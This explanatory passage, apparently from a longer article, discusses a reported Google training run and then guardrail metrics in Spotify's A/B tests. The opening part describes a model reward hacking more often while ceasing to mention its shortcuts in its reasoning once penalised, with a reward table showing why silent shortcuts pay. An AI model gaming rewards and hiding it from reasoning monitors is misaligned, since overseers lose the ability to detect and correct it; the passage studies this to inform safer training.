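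Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a sample of work at the start, and that shortcuts increased in line with those features. It would then take 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would fall by about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would roughly quadruple, from about 11 to 46. The 61% drop in terminology therefore greatly overstates the fall in shortcuts that the model mentioned.

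A larger weight would not have helped. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 more than an honest attempt, and the model loses 3 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Reward at a penalty of 3 | Reward at a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | −2 | −29 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The silent shortcut scores best at either weight. The penalty makes the open shortcut score worse than an honest attempt, so it can teach honesty to a model that never discovers the silent shortcut, but it favours concealment once the model discovers it.

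The penalty made the model's reasoning a less reliable sign of shortcuts as the run went on, unlike the fuel gauge in the delivery example, which was faulty from the start. Someone checking for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

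Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The 26% rise in signs of hacking is harder to interpret, since a model may discover more shortcuts as training continues, with or without a penalty. The size of the effect may also differ elsewhere, because this was a small run at one company, and Cheng notes that Gemini models have tended to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

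### Guardrail metrics in product tests

Online companies use a similar idea to decide whether to release a finished change. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or the new one. It compares the groups on success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it should not make worse, such as the share of users who come back the following week.

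The music-streaming company Spotify says on the website of its testing platform, Confidence, that it ships a change if the change is significantly better on at least one success metric and significantly non-inferior on every guardrail. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* explains how the company combines the separate tests into one decision.

"Non-inferior" means that the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin. With the usual 5% error rate, a guardrail passes if

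> observed change − 1.645 × standard error ≥ −margin

The left-hand side is a cautious estimate of the change that allows for chance variation in the sample. If the true loss equals the margin, the change has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance falls as the loss grows.

Suppose 40% of users normally come back the following week, and the company sets a margin of 1 percentage point. The table compares the non-inferiority test with the weaker inferiority test, which blocks a change only if the metric is significantly worse.

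| Users per version | Observed change (points) | Cautious estimate (points) | Non-inferiority test | Inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −2.0 | −4.5 | Fails | Does not block |
| 20,000 | −0.3 | −1.1 | Fails | Does not block |
| 50,000 | −0.3 | −0.8 | Passes | Does not block |
| 200,000 | −0.6 | −0.9 | Passes | Blocks |

In the first row, the observed loss is twice the margin, but the sample is so small that the loss could be due to chance. The change passes the inferiority test because the data don't prove harm, but it fails the non-inferiority test because they don't rule out a loss larger than the margin. In the last row, the company can be confident that the change does some harm, but also that the harm is within the margin. The change therefore passes the non-inferiority test, whose margin works like the tolerance in a conditional penalty.

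The stricter test needs more users. The second and third rows have the same observed change, but only the one with the larger sample passes. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* also offers the inferiority test and notes that this test doesn't increase the sample size an experiment needs.

If a company has five success metrics and needs only one to improve, it has five chances of a lucky win, so it should make each test stricter. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that non-inferiority guardrails need no such adjustment, because a change has to pass all of them. A change that does unacceptable harm on one metric has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, and adding more tests can't raise its chance of passing them all.

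Extra guardrails make it harder for a harmless change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance of passing each guardrail, which takes more users.

### What repeated screening selects

A guardrail accepts or rejects a finished change. It doesn't train an optimiser, and no reward depends on how far the change passes or fails. Once a change is within every margin, the team gains nothing under the rule by improving its guardrail metrics further.

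But a company that screens many changes may still select some that passed by chance, as with the noisy fuel measurements. If a team runs 14 independent tests on variants that each lower the true return rate by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Companies do run many tests for each success. InfoQ (2025) reports that only about 12% of Spotify's experiments produce a winning change, although 64% teach the company something useful, and that many experiments are meant to limit risk rather than raise engagement.

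Small true losses can also accumulate. Spotify warns that losses in an unwatched metric, such as 0.2% from a single change, compound over thousands of decisions. A hundred losses of that size would lower the metric by about 18%. A guardrail with a 1% margin could pass every one if each test compares the new version only with the current one. Feng and colleagues found the same drift in updates to medical software. Spotify could detect it by keeping a small group of users on an older version and comparing them with everyone else.

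Spotify's accounts are good evidence of how the company makes decisions, but they don't show how its products would have fared under another rule. They do explain why the company wants protection even when a team has no reason to game a metric. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* points out that a bug is enough to make things worse.
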